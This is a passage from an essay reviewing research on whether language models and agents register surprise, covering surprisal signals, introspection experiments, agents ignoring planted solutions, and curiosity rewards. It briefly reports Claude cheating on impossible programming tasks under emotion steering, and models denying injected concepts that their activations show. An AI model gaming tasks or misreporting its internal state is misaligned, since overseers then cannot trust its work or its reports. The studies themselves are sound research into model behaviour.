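A relation like this doesn't require a state of surprise. After three heads, Machine A, the Bayesian coin forecaster, has an entropy of 0.21 nats. A fourth head would lower it to 0.13, and a tail would raise it to 0.69. Machine A would become less certain after the improbable tail simply because it applies Bayes' rule.

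The steering test is stronger evidence. G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed and steered the activity in the first 40 layers towards the average for a chosen surprisal bin. The output entropy rose when they steered towards a high-surprisal bin and fell when they steered towards a low-surprisal one, by roughly the difference in surprisal between the bins. Entropy is also easy to decode, but steering along the curve that represents it, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the actual output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web pages.

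So Llama has an internal signal that tracks surprisal and affects how confident its next prediction is. G. and Lindsey don't know how the signal has this effect. The curve may also partly reflect the kind of token, since improbable tokens are more likely to be rare words or names. A stricter test would compare the same token in contexts where the model gives it high and low probabilities.

The tests were also narrow. G. and Lindsey ran several of them only on Llama, which is far behind the leading models of 2026, and the prompts were simple questions. They didn't test a model that uses tools in a session where its own text alternates with files and error messages.

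### An answer that starts off plan

A model asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting has thousands of options, but over 50 attempts, the post-trained model's choices were much more concentrated than the base model's. The same was true of sports, philosophers and five other subjects. The post-trained model seems to have largely settled on a topic before it writes anything.

G. and Lindsey disrupted this plan by writing the first few words of the answer themselves, a technique known as prefilling. The opening "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, but after the open request about a food, it usually conflicts with the food the model was about to choose. In all eight subjects, the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher when the opening conflicted with its plan. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had no firm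 plan and the opening narrowed its options. The base model's result makes it unlikely that the post-trained model was less certain just because the open request was vaguer.

The researchers also tested whether Llama could report the mismatch. They told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it to finish the answer and then give a verdict. In the five subjects where short openings reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

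To find out what the verdict depended on, researchers replaced the stored activity for the user's question with activity from a matching specific question. For example, the visible text still asked for any food, but the stored activity came from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight subjects, a swap in the other direction could make Llama label answers it had chosen freely as prefilled.

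The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete. Llama therefore seems to compare the answer with its stored intention when it gives its verdict, rather than rely on a signal left over from when "Haggis is" appeared. G. and Lindsey confirmed this by splitting the effect of the swap in two. The part along the directions for surprisal and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect.

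An opening that departs from Llama's plan thus makes Llama less certain. Llama can also report that the opening wasn't its own, but this report doesn't depend on the surprisal signal. Psychologists who ask people how surprised they are assume that the answer draws on the surprise itself, an assumption that would fail here. The report still carries information, because it changes when Llama's stored intention changes. It arguably comes closer than the surprisal signal to Davidson's requirement of being aware of the contrast between an earlier belief and a new one, although Llama compares an intention with a text.

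### The inverse frequency effect

Surprise often leads people to change their expectations. If in-context updating works by correcting errors, then the less expected a sentence is, the more it should change a model's later predictions.

Psycholinguists test this in people with sentence structures that have the same meaning. English speakers can say "The doctor gave the judge a book" or "The doctor gave a book to the judge". After hearing or reading one structure, people are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if the words are different. "Give" appears less often in the version with "to", so people expect that version less, and it has a stronger influence on what they say next, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect.

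One theory is that people repeat sentence structures because a recently used structure stays active in memory for a while. That alone would make the tendency to repeat equally strong for every verb. Another theory is that people constantly predict the structure of what they hear and adjust in proportion to their errors, which implies the inverse frequency effect.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested language models for the inverse frequency effect, using 22 verbs. They first updated GPT-2's weights on one sentence at a time. Weight updates are driven by error, and the effect appeared as expected. They then kept the weights fixed and put the sentence in the context. Every model tended to repeat the structure of that sentence, but none of the three sizes of GPT-2 showed the inverse frequency effect. Llama 2 showed it unreliably.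 GPT-3 showed it clearly when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave her a book", and only marginally otherwise.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, also found that less probable sentences had more influence, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Words that appeared in both sentences mattered more. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models learn the effect from traces it leaves in what people write. A model could then show the pattern by imitation, without correcting errors of its own.

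Simple counting can produce the inverse frequency effect, although Zhou and colleagues assumed, following arguments from psycholinguistics, that only error-driven learning can. Suppose a reader has seen a verb in eight sentences, one of them with "to", and forecasts the "to" structure with the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.20. Another sentence with "to" would raise the forecast to 3/11, or 0.27, while one without it would lower the forecast only to 2/11, or 0.18. The unexpected sentence changes the forecast four times as much. The new forecast equals the old one plus 1/11 of the error, but the reader only has to update a tally, not calculate the error. The inverse frequency effect in a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an error signal inside it.

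In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for such a signal directly, mainly in Llama 2 13B. They gave the model several example sentences with the same verb and structure, and averaged its activity at the verb of the sentence that followed. They added this average to the model's activity on a new sentence with no examples before it. This made the structure of the examples more likely from layer 15 of 40 onwards.

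The averages also contained each verb's usual preference for one structure. When the researchers replaced every preference with its opposite, the relation between preference and influence reversed, which shows that the preference affected later predictions. They then defined an error:

error = (verb's usual probability of the "to" structure) − (1 if the examples used it, 0 if not)

For a verb that takes "to" 20% of the time, the prediction error is −0.8 after examples with "to" and +0.2 after examples without it. The researchers found a direction in the model's average activity that corresponded to this error. Changing the activity along that direction shifted later predictions much as error correction would.

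But without this editing, the averages didn't produce the inverse frequency effect. Verbs that usually take "to" pushed later sentences further towards "to", the opposite of what error correction implies. The model contains information about error, and altering that information changes the model's predictions, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it to update. Zhou and colleagues took activity only from the verb, so they could have missed an error signal later in the sentence. They also warn that their measure of error largely reflects which structure the examples used.

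### Injected thoughts and disowned words

A model might also detect that something is wrong with its own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added a concept's representation to their activity on some trials. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it made essentially no false reports on trials without an injection. It reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

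The explanation in the prompt helped greatly. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

A model's internal activity can also contain signs of an injection that the model denies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model almost always denied the injection, although its internal activity showed clear signs of it that faded in the last layers. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's failure to report a mismatch is therefore poor evidence that its internal activity contains no sign of one.

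Lindsey suggests that a model might detect injected thoughts with a mechanism that responds when its activity departs from what is normal for the context. Such a mechanism would resemble a surprise signal, but this is speculation. An injection also isn't a failed prediction, because the researcher changes the model's activity without changing the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also tests models by asking whether they detect an injected thought, so the same distinction applies.

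In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the first word that a sentence brought to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, and it usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey injected the concept of bread while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer didn't have this effect.

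Claude evidently compares the word with its own earlier activity, much as Llama compares an answer with its stored intention. In both cases, a question prompts the check, and the mismatch is with what the model was going to write, not with a belief about the world. The Claude experiment worked best slightly past the middle of the model's layers, while the detection of injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

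### Representing surprise and being surprised

Claude also represents the concept of surprise. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting "surprised" direction makes word fragments such as "shock" and "stun" more likely to come next. One prompt they used to check this direction came from a user whose best friend of twenty years had just admitted to making up her whole life story.

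The surprise in that prompt is the user's. Claude can represent it without having predicted anything about the friend, just as a novelist can write about a character's shock at an event the novelist planned months ago.

The concept of surprise and a failed prediction can occur separately. Near the end of a story with an obvious twist, the words "Anna gasped" may be easy to predict, so their surprisal is low even though they describe surprise. A stray digit in a recipe has high surprisal, but nobody in the text is surprised. Researchers could use texts like these to check whether the "surprised" direction responds to a model's own failed predictions. G. and Lindsey's surprisal direction comes from Llama and the "surprised" direction comes from Claude, so these two studies can't show whether the directions are related.

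Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that Claude's "surprised" direction becomes much more active when a user mentions an attached contract and there is no attachment. Claude itself may have expected a document and registered that it was missing. Or it may have recognised a situation in which a person would be surprised, which is useful for predicting text whether or not Claude had expected anything. Warning Claude beforehand that the attachment would be missing could help separate these explanations. If the direction still became active, that would suggest the second.

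Emotion directions can influence behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it towards "desperate". But the behavioural effects they describe involve emotions such as desperation, calm and anger, and don't isolate surprise.

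*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) treats these findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions, and notes that the directions for the speaker's own emotions overlap with those derived from stories about other people. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) similarly objects that a model may be reproducing patterns in emotional writing. Claude could still have a surprise signal of its own, but the direction derived from stories isn't enough to establish one. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

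### Which roles have an analogue

The table compares these findings with the six roles of surprise in people.

| Role of surprise | Closest analogue so far | What researchers have yet to test |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on expectation | Llama's activity tracks surprisal | whether the same token produces a different signal when the model expects it |
| Carries a general message | steering the signal changes confidence in many contexts | whether the signal affects anything besides confidence |
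| Interrupts | none | whether the signal makes a model break off what it is writing |
| Redirects attention | none | whether later tokens draw more on an unexpected token |
| Starts an analysis | models compare an answer with their earlier intention when asked | whether the surprisal signal can start such a check |
| Leads to revision | unlikely sentence structures can have more influence | whether an error signal causes the difference |

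The second role is less certain than it appears. Llama represents surprisal along one direction when it reads its own replies and along an almost unrelated direction when it reads another model's replies in the same chat format. A part of the network that used the signal in both settings would have to read both directions. The verdict about prefilled answers doesn't depend on either direction.

Interruption would also have to take a different form than it does in people. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers, so it can't pause over an improbable one. It can interrupt itself only by writing something different, such as a remark that the last step looks wrong. Higher entropy makes such a change possible but isn't itself an interruption.

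Belief revision may be the easiest role to test, because researchers can alter Llama's surprisal representation without changing the evidence. They could show the model three heads and then a tail, but hold the representation at its level for an expected result. If the forecast for the next flip still fell to 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires for the coin from the bag, the representation would not be driving the update.

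## Whether surprise leads to inquiry and lasting learning

Surprised people often look for the cause and expect something different next time. A system could have an internal signal of surprise, as Llama seems to, without doing either. Some of the best evidence about whether surprise leads to inquiry and learning comes from babies. They can't say they are surprised, so psychologists have had to show what surprise makes them do.

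### What surprised infants do

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged 11 months. In one event, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top was visible above the screen. When an experimenter lifted the screen, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through.

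Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a sound, such as a squeak, played from a hidden place. To test whether infants had connected the toy with the sound, the experimenter moved that toy and a new one together and played the sound again. Infants who had seen the impossible outcome turned towards the original toy. Those who had seen the ordinary outcome showed no sign of having learned the connection.

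When Stahl and Feigenson played a different sound in the test, infants didn't turn towards the toy that had done something odd, which suggests that they didn't just like looking at it. The impossible event didn't simply make infants more alert either, because they failed to learn the sound of a new toy that the experimenter brought in straight afterwards.

In another experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the toy they had watched and a new one. They preferred the toy they had watched after an impossible event, but had no preference after an ordinary one. They also handled the toy according to what it had done, banging one that had seemed to pass through a wall and dropping one that had seemed to hover in mid-air.

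Banging and dropping look like tests of the right hypothesis, but infants could also have been trying to re-enact what they saw. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) separated these possibilities by showing infants the impossible event and then turning the wall round to reveal a large hole in it. Infants no longer preferred the toy, and those who looked at the hole for longer ignored the toy more. This suggests that they had been searching for an explanation, which the hole provided, because arousal or a wish to re-enact the event should have persisted after they saw the hole.

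The experiments were small, with ten infants per condition in the 2015 study, and the difference in dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) looked for signs of surprise in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds and couldn't confirm them. The sound test came moments after the lesson, so it shows that surprise helped infants learn, but not that they remembered the squeak the next day.

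### A planted answer

A language model agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents investigate something useful that they had no reason to expect, by planting the complete solution to a task in a place where the agent was likely to come across it.

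The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified has tasks that involve repairing real software. In both, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated apps, and for this benchmark they added a command to the help page, with a note that it returned the complete solution to the task. For each attempt, they recorded whether the file or command was displayed to the agent and whether the agent then opened or used it.

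| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw it / used it | SWE-Bench: saw it / used it | AppWorld: saw it / used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The agents badly needed the help. Without a planted solution, gpt-oss-120b solved 40 to 46% of the tasks at its first attempt.

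On Terminal-Bench, when gpt-oss-120b saw the solution, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On SWE-Bench, giving the model a dedicated file editor raised the share of tasks it solved from 47% to 51%, but lowered the share of attempts in which it used the planted file from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with a familiar tool goes straight to the routine it has learned for that tool.

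Narrow training seems to have a similar effect. A model trained on AppWorld tasks used the planted command less often than one trained on a wider range of terminal tasks (3.7% against 6.3%). The narrowly trained model solved more AppWorld tasks on the first attempt, but the more broadly trained model solved slightly more over ten attempts. The researchers also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents use what they found, but none worked. One of these removed files and put them back halfway through a task.

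Agents might have noticed the solution and chosen not to use it. To check, Engländer and colleagues had another model classify what each agent wrote after seeing the solution. The classifier found no cases in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. But it had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating, which is a plausible concern for a model trained not to cheat.

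This explanation is not very convincing for Terminal-Bench. The prompt already told agents to investigate every file they found, including this one, and renaming the file "README.md" made no difference. A message asking the agent to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised use from 37% to 53%, though it gave no new permission. The explanation is more plausible for AppWorld, where agents almost never took the complete solution that the help page openly advertised.

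Most agents didn't mention the solution in their written reasoning. This is only limited evidence that they didn't notice it, because the Qwen model that denied having injected thoughts still showed clear signs of them in its internal activity. All the models in these experiments are open models from 2025, well behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Stronger agents and broken expectations

*Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated robot that carried out 24 household requests, such as finding keys. The researchers gave each house a shortcut without telling the robot. In some houses an arrow on the floor pointed to the room with the requested item, and in others the items followed a fixed cycle of rooms. The shortcut was right for 20 requests and wrong for the other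 four.

Three of the four agents used the shortcut. They went to the right room first 14 to 26 percentage points more often than in matched houses without a working shortcut. When the shortcut indicated the wrong room, GPT-6.1 Sol entered that room 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance.

Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that failures did not make the agents sceptical, but a shortcut that is right 20 times out of 24 is still worth following after it fails. The explanations that the prompt asked agents to write before each action are stronger evidence. In 60 episodes with four failures each, no agent remarked on finding a room unexpectedly empty. However, an agent that merely follows arrows may not have learned to expect anything, so some of those failures might not have contradicted an expectation.

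The same houses contained a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip. All four models always described the danger as growing when they were shown the pictures in order and had no other task. During the household task, three of them never did so, and Gemini did so in 13% of episodes. Across all 60 episodes, only one warning reached the owner.

So the agents could recognise the pattern but usually didn't look for it. Asking them to mention anything unusual helped, with GPT-6.1 Sol describing the shortcut in 53% of episodes, up from 7%. But asking also led to more false alarms, and Claude Opus 5.5 claimed patterns that weren't there in 79% of control episodes, up from 33%. Such an instruction is a poor substitute for surprise because it applies whether or not anything unexpected has happened.

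Agents can also notice a conflict and ignore it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They then edited the data to remove the evidence for the right answer or reverse it to support a different one. Claude agents got 95% right with the original data and 83% with no data. In just 41% of cases, they got the original question right, responded to the missing evidence and followed the reversed evidence. One agent wrote that the gene PECAM1 was missing from its data and then answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left".

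An agent can update correctly and still keep its original answer. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 on a textbook fact, and the data favour the alternative by 100 to 1, Bayes' rule leaves odds of 10 to 1 on the textbook. A biologist would then suspect the data, but would presumably also mention the conflict. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten tasks, agents followed the reversed evidence 93% of the time instead of 58%. They could evidently read the data, but were less likely to follow it when they could draw on what they already knew about the genes. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) studies this problem in simulated universes with altered laws of physics. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2, so the familiar law is wrong there.

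Studies of older agents found more basic problems. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Agents collected evidence and went on without using it in 68% of the records examined, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. The surrounding software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. The figures on belief revision come from Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels of what agents wrote, so they leave out any revision that an agent didn't put into words.

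*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) gave agents occasional false results while they worked through the logic of published neuroscience papers. The agents often accepted these results without repeating the study. But many models did no better than chance when asked directly whether such a result was valid, so the false results may not have conflicted with anything the models believed.

### The noisy television

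If agents don't investigate surprises by themselves, one remedy is to reward them for being surprised. Researchers in reinforcement learning tried this decades ago. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes early programs that earned a reward whenever their predictions were wrong, which was meant to steer them towards things they had yet to learn. But some things always remain unpredictable, so a program rewarded this way may watch random static on a television indefinitely.

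Suppose an agent can press a switch or watch a television. The switch always turns on a lamp, but the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. The television shows a black or white screen at random with equal probability, and the agent already knows this. The table gives prediction error as surprisal, in bits.

| Attempt | Lamp: error | Lamp: fall in error | Television: error | Television: fall in error |
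|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 |

From the second attempt onwards, an agent rewarded for error gets more reward from the television than from the switch. If the agent is rewarded for reducing its error, usually called learning progress, it gets nothing from the television. It plays with the switch while there is still something to learn, and then has a reason to try something else. Rewarding Bayesian surprise also avoids the trap in this example, because the static doesn't change the agent's beliefs, just as a roll of 37 doesn't change anyone's view of a fair die.

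*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that infants who attended only to the most surprising events could also get stuck on something random, such as the pattern of raindrops.

Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because the agent has to compare two noisy averages. This difficulty affected WorldLLM, a system that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, which uses a language model to write hypotheses about how its environment works, revise them after each result, and choose further actions. The version rewarded for prediction error did best, while a version rewarded for learning progress suffered from poor estimates of that progress. Rewarding error works as long as the environment contains nothing that stays unpredictable, such as a television showing random images.

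### Systems that use surprise

Surprise can also decide what a system remembers. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a memory to a language model in the form of a small network whose weights change as the model reads. Each piece of text supplies a key k and a value v, and the memory M tries to produce the value from the key. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The researchers use the gradient of this error, which gives the direction and size of the correction, as their measure of surprise. The memory then changes as follows:

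S_t = η S_(t−1) − θ ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

Here θ sets how strongly the memory responds to a new error, η carries some of the last surprise forward, and α makes old contents fade. Without carry-over or fading, a memory consisting of a single number that should be 1 changes more when its error is larger. If it is 0, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, and with θ at 0.25 the memory moves by 0.5. If it is already 0.9, it moves by only 0.05. The carry-over is included because the text after a surprising event is often worth remembering too, even if it is easy to predict.

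In the researchers' tests, models with this memory could find a stated fact in texts of more than two million tokens, and did so more accurately than the other models tested. Google researchers later built Hope, a successor with several memories that change at different speeds.

Unlike Llama's surprisal signal, the error in Titans has a known function. If an engineer set θ to zero, the memory would stop storing anything new. But the error is a narrow kind of surprise, since it measures how badly the memory recalled a value, not how improbable the next word was under the model. It also triggers storage without any search for a cause. Whether the change lasts depends on the operator, who can keep the altered memory for the next session or start with a fresh one.

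AutoDiscovery uses surprise to choose questions. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2026) designed it to search datasets for findings without being given a research goal. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and the system estimates the model's belief in it before and after running an analysis on real data. As Amayuelas and colleagues describe it, the Bayesian surprise between the two beliefs is the reward for a tree search, which explores further in branches that have changed the model's belief.

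On 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more results that surprised the model than competing search methods did with the same budget. Human experts also found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising. This suggests that the model's beliefs can help identify what people don't yet know, though a result can surprise an expert because it is a fluke in the data.

In AutoDiscovery, surprise leads to further inquiry within the search, but the results stay in the search tree and the model's weights don't change. If the model were later shown the same hypothesis without the tree, it would probably give its old belief, and the same data could surprise it again.

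*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) takes a simpler approach, a protocol that requires an agent to record its belief in each hypothesis and tie every change to a piece of evidence. Without the protocol, an agent collected evidence and then moved on to further hypotheses or tests without stating a revised belief. With it, the hypotheses the agent eventually supported and those it rejected started with similar credences and finished with clearly different ones. Here too, agents could do more with evidence than they did unprompted. The protocol doesn't need a surprise signal because it requires a revision after every result, expected or not.

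### Five commitments

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that ordinary language model agents aren't curious. An agent's software can produce more varied ideas by raising the temperature or drawing a hundred answers instead of one, but this only takes more samples from the same distribution. They think a curious agent must predict what its actions will do and choose actions it expects to improve those predictions. They set out five commitments and behavioural tests for the first four.

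| Commitment | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond | The agent forecasts the result of an action, and a tester scores the forecast |
| Update from interaction | Its forecasts for new cases improve more than those of an agent that didn't see the results |
| Act to learn | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when the tester disables the signal behind this preference |
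| Retain the improvement | Its forecasts stay better after the tester clears the context, but not after the tester also clears its stored memory |
| Choose what to investigate | None, and only open-ended curiosity requires it |

Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One generates varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the experiment for which the predictions differ most, and uses the result to choose the next one. Only the second is curious by this standard, even if both make the same discovery.

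The infants did quite well on the first three commitments. They expected a wall to stop a toy, learned more after it didn't, and chose actions that suited the puzzle. Perez and Feigenson's hole in the wall removed the infants' reason to investigate, and they stopped, which resembles the test for the third commitment. The fourth is open because these experiments didn't measure what the infants retained.

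Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept, for the first two commitments, the defense that a language model's in-context updating already amounts to learning from interaction. They object that nothing makes the model choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that any improvement is lost when the text leaves the context.

The second objection is correct for a model without a memory. The first is harder to establish, because a model with fixed weights could work out which experiment would be most informative and choose it, just as a fixed program can apply Bayes' rule. The question is whether models do this. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves count WorldLLM as meeting the first four commitments with its weights unchanged. For systems whose inner workings are unclear, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is more careful than their headline claim that current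 agents don't explore curiously. Part of their evidence for the headline claim comes from Engländer and colleagues' work with planted solutions, which used 2025 models.

Another reply is that agents can keep written records between attempts. Reflexion stores an agent's reflections on its failures, and Voyager builds a library of working programs. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that neither system makes predictions and scores them, so neither can identify the action it would learn most from.

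Rahman and colleagues' robots give another reason to doubt that storage is the main obstacle. GPT-6.1 Sol kept much of the information it needed but didn't put it together. After its episodes, it recognised 84% of the patterns on a checklist but mentioned only 2% in a handover note to a colleague. With a larger context, it recalled 40% of the patterns instead of 18% when asked about anything unusual, but the share it noticed while working rose only from 2% to 7%.

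### What deployed models keep

Most deployed models still learn from use only by storing text, such as notes about a user. Sutton thinks this isn't enough, because he wants the process that built the model's concepts to continue.

The few exceptions include Cursor's Tab and, as Javed told Sequoia Capital, its Composer model. Models like these change in response to use, but any one person's use has little effect because each update draws on so many users. Javed complained that he had to compete with 100,000 other users over what the model should learn, when he wanted to teach his own copy something specific.

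Updating a model on a single user's data is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting. The same weights support many abilities, so adjusting all the weights to fit one new example can damage what the model already knew. A large batch reduces the problem because a change that helps with one example but hurts with many others mostly cancels out.

Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, which the network would also learn, so that most weights would barely change in response to a new example. The network would also keep getting new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety it starts with. Sutton and his colleagues have published an algorithm for supplying these units, called continual backpropagation. Javed doubts that these methods would simply work on an existing model. He thinks a model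 would have to be trained with them from the start to learn how to learn. This is a plan for the next few years, and today's assistants don't do it.

Frequent weight updates wouldn't guarantee that a model reacts to surprise. A model that trained on every conversation overnight would meet Sutton's demand for lasting change, but during the day it could still encounter an unexpectedly empty room and not comment on it.

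### Surprise without lasting memory

Sutton argued that language models aren't surprised, because an unexpected event doesn't change them. If he meant that surprise requires a lasting change, people with severe amnesia are a counterexample.

In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and keep something in mind while he attended to it, but he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. If someone with this condition opened a drawer for their glasses and found a live frog, they might jump back, ask who put it there, and conclude that the glasses must be somewhere else. Half an hour later they would remember none of it and could be just as surprised again. It would be strange to deny that they were surprised the first time just because they kept no memory of it.

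This resembles a language model that finds an unexpected error, investigates it, rewrites the program, and keeps no trace once the conversation ends. If the model investigated because the error was unexpected, that remains true after it loses the memory. The comparison shows only that the model's fixed weights can't settle whether it was surprised.

Amnesia also rarely prevents all lasting learning. Over several days, Molaison became much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised. The psychologist Édouard Claparède reported in 1911 that he had hidden a pin in his hand while greeting a woman with amnesia. She soon forgot this unpleasant surprise, but later refused to shake his hand and couldn't properly explain why. A model with fixed weights and no stored notes retains nothing from an experience once its context is gone.

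Sutton could also reply that he is mainly concerned with intelligence, and that amnesia is a severe handicap. Molaison needed care for the rest of his life, and a scientist who forgot every experiment by the next morning would make little progress without excellent notes. Molaison's case supports Sutton on that point. It is reasonable to require lasting change from a system that is supposed to get better at its job, but that requirement is too strict for surprise alone.

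## What tests of confidence can show about understanding

Despite his amnesia, Henry Molaison could still use most of what he had learned before his operation. A system can therefore understand a subject without learning anything more about it, and a language model with fixed weights might do the same. It is hard to tell whether one does, and good calibration isn't enough to show it, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. Researchers have other tests, such as whether a system declines the questions it would get wrong, and some interpret the results as evidence of more than well-calibrated guessing.

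### Two meanings that can be tested

A barometer's needle drops before rain because both depend on air pressure. A forecaster who has learned only that a low needle goes with rain will predict rain when a child pushes the needle down, while one who knows that pressure moves the needle will ignore the push.

In this section, understanding means using an internal model of how the things in a domain depend on one another. Such a model supports inferences that the system never met in training, and predictions about interventions, where someone reaches in and changes one of the things. Pattern completion means relying on features that merely went with correct answers in training. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the forecasters agree about

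P(rain | needle low)

but disagree about

P(rain | do(needle low))

where "do" means that somebody has set the needle.

These definitions concern what a system relies on, regardless of how it was trained. Even if a model learned only to continue text, that text describes many interventions, and an internal model of the domain might help it to continue the text. The definitions also allow for degrees of understanding. A forecaster that ignores the child may still go wrong when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where the pressure is lower whatever the weather. A test can therefore show how far a system's understanding extends, but a yes or no will usually be too crude.

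### Dolphins, monkeys and the chance to decline

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in animals for thirty years. They disagree about whether animals have metacognition, the ability to monitor and control their own thinking, or have only learned which situations turn out badly.

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which a dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after a very low tone, and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

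Hampton argued in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) that this result and many like it have simpler explanations than the animal knowing when it is unsure. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the dolphin and the third paddle is worth 0.7. If the dolphin has been right 95% of the time with low tones and 55% of the time with tones near 2,100, it only has to learn how much reward answering each tone usually brings. It will then answer the low tones and decline those near 2,100, without assessing its own state of mind.

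Hampton calls this a public mechanism, because anyone listening can hear the pitch of the tone. Hesitation is another public cue, since an animal could learn that hesitating between two paddles precedes mistakes. Alternatively, the responses may compete, so that the animal chooses the third paddle whenever neither of the others attracts it strongly. A private mechanism would depend on information that only the animal has. For example, if someone asks whether you remember a book's title, you can check your memory and predict your own success better than an onlooker could.

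In 2001, Hampton tried to isolate a private mechanism. Two monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test of which picture it had been. A right answer earned a peanut, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. They had to choose before the test appeared, so neither hesitation nor competition between the responses could explain the choice. The monkeys declined more often after longer delays, but a delay is also a public cue. Public cues are a less easy explanation for why the monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests Hampton made them take. But a noise or an itch while the picture was on the screen might have spoiled the memory and also served as a cue to decline.

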